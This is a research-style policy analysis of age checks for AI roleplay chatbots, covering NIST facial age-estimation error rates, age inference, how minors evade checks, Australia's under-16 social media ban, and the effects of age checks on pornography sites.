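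Rules like these could protect a 15-year-old whom the age check mistook for an adult, and they could also protect adults if lawmakers applied them to every version. Companies could comply without checking anyone's passport. But applied in full, the school standards would abolish roleplay, which depends on characters that can imply emotions. Lawmakers would have to choose the duties that still allow fiction, such as responding to a suicidal user or not pressing someone to stay when they want to leave. CMS acknowledges that the design approach may need more research and bring its own difficulties.

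Few advocates of design rules would abandon age checks. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) recommends building safety into products and having outside auditors test age-prediction systems. It also calls for American states to agree on a common approach to age verification, which it describes as "a starting point rather than a catch-all solution."

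### Offer no erotic or intimate mode

Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman said in October 2025 that Microsoft would not build chatbots for erotica. He had argued earlier that companies should not make AI that seems to be a person, because users would come to believe it had feelings. OpenAI's advisers on well-being also opposed an erotic mode, partly out of concern for adults.

If a company doesn't offer an adult mode, a child can't get into one through a mistaken age check. The company also avoids the technical trouble OpenAI had in building one. Leaving out an adult mode is probably the safest choice for a company whose main business is something else.

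A ban on erotic roleplay is much harder to defend as a law for everyone than as a company's own policy. Written erotica is legal for adults in Britain and the United States, and many people use it without harm. Lawmakers would need evidence that the chatbot version is considerably more dangerous than a book. If only the cautious companies abstain, adults who want erotic roleplay will get it from the others.

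### Civil-liberties objections

Age checks also affect adults who only want to read or talk anonymously. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported the challengers in *Paxton* partly for this reason. The majority answered that adults have long had to show their age to get material barred to children. But a shop assistant who glances at a driving license usually keeps no copy, whereas an online service might. Regulators reply that a check need not reveal much. With open banking, for example, the service learns only whether the user is over 18.

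That protection depends on who runs the check. The NYU center argues that scrutiny gives OpenAI good reasons to guard such data, while smaller companies might be tempted to use it for advertising. The permissive end of the roleplay market consists largely of small companies, so this is a serious objection to requiring age checks there without strict rules on what data the companies may keep.

Critics also say the laws cover too much. Civil-liberties and privacy groups have called the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. If every chatbot user had to verify their age, people would need to pass a check for homework help and medical questions as well as companionship. The British plan answers this objection better, because adults who never want explicit features would not have to prove their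 age.

Minors have rights to information and expression, and Lueks and colleagues warn that restricting their access can harm them. Measures to stop children from getting around age checks can raise the same problem. Britain considered restricting children's use of VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and the NSPCC, a children's charity, objected that children also need VPNs for privacy. DSIT decided not to ban or age-gate VPNs, though it said it would act if services failed to deal with circumvention.

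## How accurately can a service tell adults from minors?

An age check can wrongly class a minor as an adult (false acceptance) or an adult as a minor (false rejection). Operators can usually reduce one error only by allowing more of the other, so an accuracy figure is of little use without both rates. The ages of the people tested also matter, because a check that stops every 12-year-old may still admit many 17-year-olds, and older teenagers are probably the minors most interested in a permissive roleplay chatbot.

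### Document checks

The user photographs a passport, driving license or other identity document and usually takes a selfie. Software reads the date of birth, looks for signs of forgery, and compares the portrait on the document with the selfie. The service receives either the date of birth or a yes or no on whether the user is an adult. A 17-year-old who submits their own genuine passport will fail, even on the day before their eighteenth birthday.

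Mistakes arise when the document is fake or belongs to someone else, such as an older sibling the software can't distinguish from the user. Operators seem to vary in how carefully they check for this. When Ofcom asked services how they ensured their evidence was trustworthy, only a few said that they or their suppliers tested documents for authenticity or required them to be government-issued. Most services that matched photo IDs explained little. Most services said they don't routinely repeat the check for active users, so they would not notice if a different person later used the account.

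Age checks work worst for adults without documents. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical review from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, rates government ID as accurate but not always available, because many people have none. If a service can't confirm these adults' ages, they are kept out of the adult tier just as if it had mistaken them for minors. Credit-card checks have a similar weakness, since many adults have no credit card.

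### How facial age estimation works

*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) divides the process into four stages. Software finds the face in the image and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. A neural network, trained on photographs labeled with people's ages, then estimates the person's age as a number, such as 22.4. Finally, the operator applies its own rule to turn that number into a decision. The network doesn't identify the person, and the service can delete the picture as soon as it has the estimate.

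Liveness detection checks that a live person is in front of the camera. Without it, a child could pass by holding up a photograph of a parent, because even a perfect age estimator would give the parent's age. Of 29 services that told Ofcom they used facial age estimation, 25 said they had liveness detection. Two others asked for video selfies, which Ofcom counts as a form of it, and the last two were looking into liveness detection.

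Age estimates vary a good deal even for one person. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed his own face every day since 2000, holding the camera the same way. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran age-estimation algorithms on 1,991 of these pictures, even the most consistent one's estimates had a standard deviation of about two years. The algorithms also tended to overestimate his age by about five years, for reasons NIST could not explain. In a one-minute video of another man, talking, smiling and frowning all changed the estimates. A teenager who can keep trying may therefore eventually get a high enough estimate. Some services limit the number of attempts or impose a wait between them.

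### What NIST's tests found

NIST also runs the main public test of this technology. Developers send in algorithms, and NIST tests them on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and a version updated to August 2025 gives results for 33 algorithms. The immigration-office photographs are the most useful for judging age checks, because they are good quality and come with the person's country of birth. There are 1,054,704 of them, showing 802,332 people (Hanaoka, 2025, *FATE*).

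Vendors and journalists most often quote the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated and true ages. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photographs, it ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. On a single set of visa photographs, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024.

But this average weights overestimates and underestimates equally, and only overestimates let minors in. To measure false acceptance, Hanaoka and colleagues counted how many people of each age the software placed at or above a challenge age, a threshold set above 18. The table gives results for six of the 33 algorithms. The columns for 16- and 17-year-olds are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth, with each group weighted equally. The last column assumes equal numbers of adults at every age from 18 to 71.

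| Developer | Mean error, ages 18–24 | 16-year-olds placed at 25 or over | 17-year-olds placed at 25 or over | 17-year-olds placed at 28 or over | Adults placed under 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.2 years | 1.2% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| Idemia (second entry) | 2.6 years | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Incode (second entry) | 3.1 years | 2.9% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| Neurotechnology (second entry) | 3.2 years | 12.0% | 16.9% | 2.7% | 14.0% |
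| Yoti (third entry) | 3.3 years | 3.9% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 5.9 years | 44.4% | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% |

The Incode, Neurotechnology and Yoti algorithms have almost the same mean error, but Neurotechnology's accepted about three times as many 17-year-olds as Incode's. Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm sent the fewest adults in this table to a second check, but only because it generally overestimated people's ages, and it accepted more than half of the 17-year-olds. An operator that chose the supplier with the fewest complaints from adults could therefore end up with the worst protection for minors. Across all 33 algorithms, the median false acceptance rate at a challenge age of 25 was 4.7% for 16-year-olds and 7.8% for 17-year-olds.

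NIST keeps adding algorithms, and Rijo dates its latest update to July 29, 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, as of May 15, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point. NIST calculates several such rates for different mixes of ages, so this one may not be comparable with the figures in the table.

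No developer leads on every measure. In one round of NIST testing, Yoti had the lowest mean error for ages 13 to 16, while Idemia had the lowest false positive rate in one of the tests (Biometric Update, *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*). The rankings also change with image resolution, the threshold and the weight given to each age (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*).

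Results at home could be worse than these. Yoti's mean error for young adults was 3.3 years on the immigration-office photographs and 4.3 years on webcam pictures from border crossings, and a selfie in a dark bedroom is more like the webcam pictures. But a live app can ask the user to face the camera or turn on a light, which NIST didn't test. Few of the services that Ofcom questioned had systematic evidence of how well their checks worked in practice.

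### Whom facial estimation misjudges most

False acceptance rates rise steeply as minors approach 18. Regula's algorithm estimated that 0.1% of 14-year-olds were 25 or older, compared with 2.4% of 17-year-olds. A low overall rate for minors can therefore result from a sample with many young children.

Accuracy also varies with sex and ethnicity. NIST doesn't record ethnicity and uses region of birth as a rough substitute. Hanaoka gives a mean error of 1.8 years for East European men and 3.3 years for East African women. The differences in false acceptance can be much larger. An algorithm from Innovatrics accepted 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average at a challenge age of 25, but it accepted 17% of girls born in East Africa, 2% of boys born there, and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. The pattern varies by product. One of Neurotechnology's algorithms accepted 84% of 17-year-old boys born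 in West Africa, and did worse with East African boys than with East African girls.

Most algorithms wrongly accepted more girls than boys. A permissive chatbot that used one of these would protect teenage girls less than teenage boys, and the difference would not show in the overall rate. The opposite error can affect men more. In the May 2026 results, Entrust's algorithm wrongly put 6.0% of females and 12.8% of males below the threshold, and both were among the lowest rates NIST had recorded. Biometric Update reports that demographic gaps are narrowing in the newest algorithms.

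### Can a challenge age make up for the errors?

Rescorla and colleagues argue that facial estimation can't reliably tell whether someone is just above or just below an age threshold. This is a serious objection because a law that sets the limit at 18 requires that distinction. People born in the same week can look years apart in age, and better software may never entirely solve this problem.

Defenders of the method reply that, with a challenge age of 25, the software only has to recognize people who are clearly adults. Everyone else goes to a second check, such as a document.

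If age estimates are right on average and their errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 years, about two-thirds of estimates fall within 3 years of the true age. The mean absolute error is then about 2.4 years, which is close to the best results in NIST's tests.

For a 16-year-old to pass a threshold of 18, the estimate must be at least 2 years too high. That is two-thirds of a standard deviation, and about 25% of estimates on a bell curve are at least that far above the average. To pass a threshold of 25, the estimate must be 9 years too high, or three standard deviations, which happens about 0.1% of the time. But a 22-year-old also needs an estimate 3 years too high to pass at 25, so 84% of the time that adult has to go through a second check. The same calculation for other ages gives these chances of passing on the face alone:

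| True age | Threshold of 18 | Threshold of 21 | Threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 18 | 50% | 16% | 1% |
| 22 | 91% | 63% | 16% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 95% |

The calculation predicts that 0.4% of 17-year-olds would pass a challenge age of 25, but Regula's algorithm accepted 2.4% of them, even though its mean error was slightly smaller than the one assumed here. Large overestimates must therefore be more common than a bell curve predicts, at least for some groups, and Hanaoka notes that errors can be lopsided. The example illustrates the trade-off well but overstates how effective the challenge age is.

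Raising the challenge age further, to 28, cut Regula's false acceptance rate for 17-year-olds to 0.5% but increased the share of adults sent to a second check from 12.6% to 19.0%.

Those adult shares would be much higher on a roleplay service. NIST's calculation spreads adults evenly over the 54 ages from 18 to 71, and only seven of those ages are under 25. Even perfectly accurate software would send the adults in those seven ages, about 13% of the total, to a second check. If half of a chatbot's adult users were under 25, the same software would send that half to a second check.

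A challenge age can therefore keep most 16- and 17-year-olds from passing a facial check, as the defenders say. For a service with young customers, though, the document check would decide most of the difficult cases, and facial estimation would mainly save older adults from having to find a passport. The document check also gives minors who fail facial estimation another chance to get through. Rescorla and colleagues think any practical system needs several methods, because some adults can't use a given method. Australia's government-backed Age Assurance Technology Trial, which reported in 2025, similarly concluded that age checks can work but that no single method suits every service.

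Many services that use facial estimation forgo much of this protection. Just under two-thirds of those Ofcom questioned applied a challenge age, most often 21 and never above 25. Four of the five social media services that used facial estimation to guard adult content had no challenge age. A lower challenge age lets substantially more minors through. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated a combined false acceptance rate for ages 13 to 17, with less weight on the younger ages. For Yoti's algorithm, the rate was 4.8% at a challenge age of 22 and 1.6% at 25, and for Regula's it was 2.1% and 0.3%.

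Dating apps offer some evidence from actual use. The four that Ofcom examined all used facial estimation without a challenge age, and two lacked liveness detection. In December 2025, 12% of British internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before most of the new child-safety duties applied. These visitors averaged between one and four hours on each app that month, which suggests that some of them got past the checks. However, the December sample was only 118 teenagers, and opening an app doesn't prove that someone passed its check. Of the users they had checked, the services later identified fewer than 0.04% as minors. Given the visits, this more likely means that the apps rarely noticed minors afterward than that very few got through. The apps have since begun adding challenge ages and liveness detection.

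### Age inference

Age inference combines the birth date a user typed in with signals from their account and behavior. A statistical model uses these to estimate the user's age, or the probability that they are a minor, and updates the estimate as more evidence comes in.

A model that infers age from conversations may mistake a teacher who prepares lessons with a chatbot for a pupil, or a 16-year-old who writes well and asks about tax for an adult. Roleplay probably makes inference harder, since a 15-year-old may write as a middle-aged detective and an adult may write as a schoolgirl in a fantasy novel. Outsiders can't easily check which groups are misjudged most often, because no public test like NIST's lets them run a company's model on people of known age.

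OpenAI's software at times classed 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. This is the best-known error rate for a chatbot. ChatGPT has about 100 million weekly users under 18, so at that rate the software would class about 12 million of them as adults, though not all of them would seek erotica.

The 12% figure is hard to interpret without knowing which minors OpenAI tested and how many adults it misclassified at the same setting. A company can lower false acceptance by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but this also misclassifies more adults. That matters little if they get a slightly more cautious homework assistant, but much more if they lose a product they pay for. OpenAI may also have improved the software since those measurements. The figure isn't directly comparable with Regula's 2.4%, because facial estimation with a challenge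 age sends difficult cases to another check.

### How the mix of users changes the result

False acceptance is the share of minors who pass the check as adults. The share of the adult version's users who are minors also depends on how many minors and adults use the service. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 300 are minors, and its check falsely accepts 12% of minors and falsely rejects 5% of adults. The adult version then admits 36 minors and 665 adults, so about 5% of its users are minors. The restricted version holds the other 264 minors and the 35 falsely rejected adults.

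In general, the minors' share of the adult version is:

(minors × false acceptance) ÷ (minors × false acceptance + adults × (1 − false rejection))

With the same check, the share of minors among admitted users falls to 1.4% if only a tenth of all users are minors, and rises to 11% if half are. Both mixes are conceivable for a roleplay service. Fewer than 10% of Character.AI's users had said they were under 18, but half of the most engaged members of its Discord group were 13 to 17. The calculation also counts people rather than hours, so if the minors who get in chat more than the adults, they will account for a larger share of the conversations.

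An operator could correctly cite the 5% as evidence that users of its adult version are overwhelmingly adults. A parent would care more about the 12% chance that the check mistakes a given child for an adult. That chance stays the same however many adults sign up.

### Ofcom's comparison of four platforms

For its July 2026 report, Ofcom tried to test age inference from outside. It asked four social media services that rely on inference how many users they were applying their child protections to, and used this as a proxy for how many users each service had identified as children. It then compared these figures with its own estimates, based on several sources, of how many children used each service.

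The companies' counts of child users often differed from Ofcom's, and for some services they were consistently lower. Ofcom concluded that some services may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users. It did not publish the figures for each platform, so outsiders can't tell even roughly how large the shortfall was.

Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation, because Ofcom's estimates included people who used the services without logging in, while the companies generally counted only accounts. Two of the four companies said they keep harmful content from all logged-out users, so a child they hadn't counted might still have been protected.

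Comparing totals can also make a company's age checks look more accurate than they are. If a service missed 100,000 children and wrongly restricted 100,000 adults, the errors would cancel out and its total would look perfect. The comparison can therefore expose a large undercount, but a match would not prove that the right people were in the right version. The four services were also social networks, so the result is a reason to distrust unproven age inference on chatbots, but it does not directly measure how well inference works there.

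### Why inference can't guard a first visit

Ofcom and Rescorla et al. both point out that a model can't infer a new user's age from their behavior until they have used the service for a while. On an adults-only service, a child could read explicit text during that time, starting with the first conversation, however accurate the model later became.

An operator with a restricted version can avoid this by giving that version to every new user until there is good evidence the person is an adult. Ofcom expects social media services to do the same with anyone their model hasn't yet judged, including people who say they are over 18. But adults have to wait or take another check, and many who came for permissive roleplay won't want to spend a week chatting about something else first.

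A service that bars minors completely has no restricted version for new users, so it needs a document check, or facial estimation with a challenge age, before the first conversation. Inference can still help afterward, for instance to detect that the person now using a verified adult's account writes like a 14-year-old.

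## How do minors get past age checks, and what ungated chatbots can they turn to?

NIST's tests measure how often software misjudges the age of the person on camera. But more accurate software would not stop a minor from presenting an adult's face, using an adult's account, or switching to a chatbot that doesn't check age.

### Routes around a check

The simplest way in is through an account whose adult owner has already passed the age check. A child may share the account with a parent, know an older brother's password, or buy the account from a stranger. Ofcom found that many services check each user only once, so they don't detect when someone else starts using the account. It suggests considering repeat checks after new log-ins or suspicious behavior. These should work well against bought accounts, because the seller is no longer there to show their face, but they work badly when the owner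 is a sibling at home who can take the check again.

Age checks can't reliably stop an adult who deliberately helps a minor get past them. A parent can look into the camera, be correctly identified as an adult, and then hand the phone back to the child. If the check is repeated, the parent can do the same thing again.

False documents and images are easier to stop. The Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell age checks, told Ofcom that fake driving licenses generated online and video-game avatars shown to the camera typically work only where a service has disabled or weakened its safeguards. The association has an interest in saying so, but liveness detection and document authenticity tests probably do stop the cruder attempts. Users post successful tricks on social media, where others copy them, so operators have to keep updating their defenses.

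A VPN can get a minor past an age check that an operator applies only where the law requires it, because it makes the user appear to be in another country. It doesn't help if the operator checks users in every country. An operator that checks only in some countries could look for other signs of location, such as a payment card, but free services often don't have that information.

Parents can report a child's account if the operator makes this practical. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report on Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, describes platforms that asked for proof, such as a lawyer's letter, that the person reporting was the child's parent. Those platforms did not always ask for the same proof when someone who claimed to be a parent vouched that a child was old enough. Other platforms checked the reported account for signs that the user was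 a child and, if they found none, left it open without checking the user's age.

### Why retries matter

Some Australian platforms let users attempt the same age check ten or more times, although good practice is no more than five, according to eSafety. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 10% chance per attempt, a minor who can try five times has a 41% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9⁵). The last column below uses *p* = 2.4%, the rate at which Regula's algorithm placed 17-year-olds at 25 or over in NIST's tests.

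| Attempts allowed | Chance of passing at 10% per attempt | Chance of passing at 2.4% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | 41% | 11% |
| 10 | 65% | 22% |

Repeated attempts by the same teenager are not independent, because the face is the same each time. If a 10% error rate meant that the software always passed one teenager in ten and never passed the other nine, retries would make no difference. Real attempts fall somewhere between that case and full independence. In NIST's tests, estimates of one man's age varied from photograph to photograph, so a teenager who looks close to the threshold age has a real chance of passing on a later attempt.

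Limiting the number of attempts helps, but requiring a different kind of check the second time helps more. eSafety gives the invented example of a 15-year-old who passes a facial check. When the teenager's father reports the account, the platform asks for another check, and the teenager chooses the face scan again because it worked before. eSafety wants platforms to require something more robust at that point, such as a bank or ID check.

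Operators can also accidentally give children another chance to get past age checks. At least one platform wrote to users who had said they were under 16, telling them they could take an age check if they had entered the wrong age. Many children who had entered their real age would naturally try it too. Some platforms blocked people for only a few hours after they entered an under-16 birth date, so a child could come back the next day and enter an earlier one.

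Even a strict cap on attempts applies to only one service. A teenager who fails the age check on one roleplay app can try four others. If those apps use different software, the results may be closer to independent than the results of five attempts at the same check.

### What British children report

In March 2026 Ofcom surveyed 2,167 children aged 11 to 17 in Great Britain about VPNs. A quarter had used one in the previous six months, rising to 31% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Only 5% said they had used one to reach content meant for older people or age-restricted features. In a separate Ofcom survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around robust age checks, and 5% said they had done so in the past year.

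Ofcom warns that both 5% figures may be too low, because children may not want to tell a researcher that they broke a rule. The figures also don't measure how often age checks fail, because they are shares of all the children surveyed, including those who never wanted anything behind a check. If a fifth of the children had wanted to get past one, 5% of all children would be a quarter of that group.

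Other figures on VPN use are higher but are weaker evidence about age checks. Estimated daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from 1.2 million before the main child-protection duties began in July 2025 to 2.2 million afterward, but the data don't show how many were children. In a survey limited to people who had viewed pornography online, 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used a VPN at some time, for any reason. Childnet, a children's charity, found that young VPN users most often gave safety and privacy as their reasons. Among children who told the nonprofit Internet Matters that they had bypassed an age check, only 7% had done so with a VPN. Restricting VPNs would therefore not stop most of the children who bypass age checks.

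Tracking software on people's devices avoids relying on what they are willing to admit. Using a panel tracked this way, Ofcom found that 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds visited dating apps before the duties took effect, and 12% did afterwards. That was about 23 of 193 teenagers in May 2025 and 14 of 118 in December. With samples this small, chance could hide a real fall of about seven percentage points, more than half of the original 12%.

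So we can't conclude from the dating data that age checks made no difference. Better-configured checks might also have been more effective, since the apps Ofcom examined had no challenge ages at the time, and two had no liveness detection.

### Australia's under-16 ban

Since December 10, 2025, ten large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Companies face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face none. The ban is a rare large-scale test of what happens when companies have to remove teenagers who already use a service and want to stay. It differs from an age check on an adult chatbot because it covers social media, has a lower age limit, and still lets children view some of the platforms without an account.

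*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and early April 2026. Of the 14- and 15-year-olds, whom the ban covers, 63.8% had used a banned platform in the previous week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18, whom it doesn't cover. The paper uses the older group's rate to estimate what the younger group would have done without a ban. The younger group's rate was 73% of the older group's, so the paper puts compliance at about 27%. Using American 14- and 15-year-olds as the comparison instead raises the estimate to 35%.

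The team also tested whether teenagers were hiding their use. It repeated the question with a randomized-response method, which adds chance to each answer so that researchers can calculate the group's rate without knowing what any individual did. This gave 64.5%, almost the same as asking directly. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents probably misunderstood the procedure, but the result suggests that Australian teenagers, who face no penalty for using the platforms, were fairly open about it.

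"Compliance" is slightly misleading here, because the law bans accounts but the survey measured use. A 14-year-old who watched YouTube without logging in would count as not complying, even though nobody had broken a rule.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) separates accounts from use. The regulator surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before or around the start of the ban and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, while the share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. About seven in ten of the children who had accounts at the start still had at least one. There was no comparison group, so the survey can't show exactly how much of the change the ban caused.

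eSafety asked the children who still had accounts why. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of account holders |
|---|---|
| The platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
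| A parent helped them get around the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing the old one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

Most of these children had not needed to get past a strict check. Half had never faced one on at least one of their accounts, and many had simply given a false age, in some cases probably years earlier. A chatbot that checked every user before the first conversation would remove both easy routes. More minors might then use someone else's face or get help from an adult, so we can't predict from the low Australian figures how common those methods would be under a stricter check.

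Parents' reports to eSafety were more favorable. In a survey of 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds in January and early February 2026, the reported share of children with accounts fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. The children were younger on average, which may explain some of the difference. Parents may also not know about some of their children's use. In the later survey, among children who said they had recently used social media, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% before the ban to 33.3% after it.

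Bursztyn and colleagues found far more evasion than eSafety did. Of their respondents, 44% mentioned a false birth date at sign-up, 42% a parent's or older sibling's account, and 30% a VPN. Respondents were asked about methods they had used or observed, so one teenager's VPN could appear in several classmates' answers. They were also older than eSafety's respondents. Neither survey gives a reliable rate for any single method, but in both, lying about age was more common than using a VPN.

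AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that 31% of children in a commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile had taken a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. That is far higher than the false acceptance rates in NIST's tables, but those were for a challenge age of 25 or more, and a 15-year-old can pass as 16 with only a small error.

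Compliance may have fallen further since then. Two members of Bursztyn's team surveyed 792 teenagers in June 2026 and found 6% compliance among 14- and 15-year-olds, according to Max Planck Society's *Social media*. The share who had used a banned platform in the past week rose from 64% to 92%. The 92% is higher than the spring figure for older teenagers whom the ban never covered, so the two samples may not be fully comparable. But compliance also fell sharply among the 93 teenagers who answered both times, so a real decline is likely.

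The researchers attribute the decline to what teenagers' friends do. In a second spring survey of 328 teenagers, those covered by the ban said on average that 68% of their peers would have to comply before they would do so themselves. They estimated that about 30% were complying. Teenagers who left a platform early found that their friends were still there, and by June half of those surveyed said they had left at least one banned platform and come back.

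Bursztyn and colleagues recommend adding measures that change social norms and individual incentives. Two of them, Leonardo Bursztyn and Angela Duckworth, disclose that they hold equity in a company that develops digital-wellness tools, and state that the company had no role in the research. eSafety and Pureprofile also found that most children were still using the platforms, which supports the researchers' low estimate of compliance.

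### Chatbots with no gate

The peer pressure that undermined Australia's ban should be weaker for chatbots. Someone who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends who stay, while leaving a roleplay app mainly means losing a character and its chat history, and the user can often recreate the character elsewhere from a short description. But a teenager can also switch to an ungated chatbot without persuading anyone else to move.

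A lightly moderated roleplay site is fairly easy to set up. The operator can rent a language model from another company or run a published one, then add a library of characters written by users. The operator need only ask users for a birth date unless a regulator objects. The four companion services in eSafety's earlier review relied mainly on self-declared age, and the law firm CMS has described smaller developers building products for teenagers Character.AI turned away.

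Regulators can fine the operator of such a site or try to have it blocked, but small operators may be abroad, and new ones can appear quickly. Ofcom has begun to ask whether search engines, app stores and operating systems should do more, because they affect which services children find. It plans to publish a report on app stores by January 2027.

A chatbot that runs on the user's own computer has no operator to pursue. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the developers of open-weight models publish theirs for anyone to download. A model with eight billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about four gigabytes, which many ordinary laptops can hold in memory. Once downloaded, the model works without an internet connection or an account. Nobody checks the user's age, or sees the conversation if a 14-year-old writes about suicide.

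The developer may have trained the model to refuse sexual requests, but other people can retrain it to comply and publish the altered version. A law could require the developer to make this harder, but that would not affect copies already downloaded. Small models tend to write less well than large commercial ones and lose track of a long story sooner. These weaknesses and the trouble of setting one up probably deter many younger children, but a determined 17-year-old could manage the setup.

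The remaining option is to put controls on the child's device. Lueks and colleagues report that Germany has introduced a requirement that operating systems and app stores include parental controls. A control that stops a child from installing unapproved software could block a local model as well as a roleplay app. But a parent has to set it up, and it does nothing on a computer that the teenager manages alone.

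### Do minors actually move?

After Australia's ban began, children used some other services more. eSafety found that the share using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. It could not tell whether the ban caused these changes or children's habits had shifted for other reasons. AdNews also reports that children moved to Discord and YouTube Kids.

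eSafety found no statistically significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who feared that children barred from social media would turn to artificial friends. It reveals little about what happens when a chatbot itself shuts minors out. Most of the Australian children still had the social media they wanted, and the question combined homework assistants with roleplay apps.

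Character.AI's ban is a more direct case, but the company's records can't show where its teenage users went. An inactive account looks the same whether its owner has given up roleplay, moved to another app or opened a new account with an adult's birth date. Traffic estimates for rival sites could show a jump in visits after the ban, but not the visitors' ages, and they would miss models that people run on their own computers.

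Tracking children's devices would better show what children use after a chatbot closes to them. In one study, Ofcom tracked which sites and apps 701 British children aged 8 to 14 used over 28 days. A similar study of chatbots would need to include 15- to 17-year-olds and start before a service closed to them, so that researchers could see what the same teenagers used next.

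## What have age checks on pornography sites achieved?

Pornography sites provide the best evidence of what happens when a whole industry has to check ages. Ofcom has tracked British children's devices since age checks became mandatory, and economists have tracked American adults' devices as state laws led sites to close. In both countries, sites that restricted access lost much of their audience, and some of those users moved to sites without restrictions.

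### What British children did

Between October 2025 and March 2026, Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used software to track 701 children aged 8 to 14 on their phones, tablets and computers for 28 days each. In that time, 54 of them (8%) visited a pornography service. The share rose with age, from 5% of 8- and 9-year-olds to 13% of 13- and 14-year-olds.

A "visit" means only that a site was open for at least one second. The software did not record whether pornography appeared on the screen, so children count as visitors even if they saw only a request to prove their age or a notice that the site was unavailable in Britain. About half of the visitors, 4% of all the children, went only to services with age checks. Another 4%, or 26 children, reached at least one service with open content and so probably saw pornography.

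Ofcom found that 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds and that most of the children tried more than one service. It infers that many were meeting age checks and leaving to look for a site without one. That is plausible, but the short visits are weak evidence for it, because visits to sites with no check were just as short. The last column below shows Ofcom's total times divided by its visit counts.

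| Where the check is | What a visitor sees first | Visits | Total time | Average visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front gate | Only the age check | 1,058 | 5 h 39 min | 19 seconds |
| Blur gate | Blurred images | 502 | 2 h 10 min | 16 seconds |
| Image gate | Clear images, not pornographic | 1,146 | 11 h 41 min | 37 seconds |
| In-video gate | The start of a video, usually up to nudity | 111 | 55 min | 30 seconds |
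| No check | Everything | 1,137 | 6 h 29 min | 21 seconds |

Children stayed longest on sites with image gates, perhaps because they browsed for a while before they discovered that they couldn't play anything.

These totals leave out one child, who made 1,441 visits to seven sites of sexually explicit anime and manga, none of which checked ages. Ofcom had good reason to exclude the child from its averages, but this child accounted for more than half of the time that all the tracked children spent on pornography services. With the child included, most of the total time was spent on sites without age checks.

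The study probably missed some children who got around the checks. On an iPhone or iPad, turning on a personal VPN switched off the tracker, so a child who used one to reach a blocked site would have disappeared from the data. Some children may also have behaved differently because they knew about the tracking, which they and their parents had agreed to. Nobody in the study was older than 14, so the results don't measure how well the checks stop the older teenagers whom facial estimation most often mistakes for adults.

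### Five children before and after

Five of the children visited pornography services both in this round of tracking and in an earlier one, before Pornhub introduced age checks in July 2025. Together they made 122 visits to Pornhub in the first round and eight in the second. Ofcom treats the fall as a sign that Pornhub's checks were effective.

Five children are too few to establish that. One heavy user could account for most of the 122 visits, and there was no comparison group. The sample includes only children who visited pornography services in both rounds, so it leaves out any who stopped after the checks began, who would be the clearest examples of the checks working. Ofcom doesn't compare the full panels because it changed how it recruited and screened families between the rounds.

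Four of the five visited more services in the second round than in the first. In the first round, one 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub and used no other pornography site. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 services, including 25 minutes on one site with no age check. Pornhub's check may have stopped him every time without reducing how much pornography he saw.

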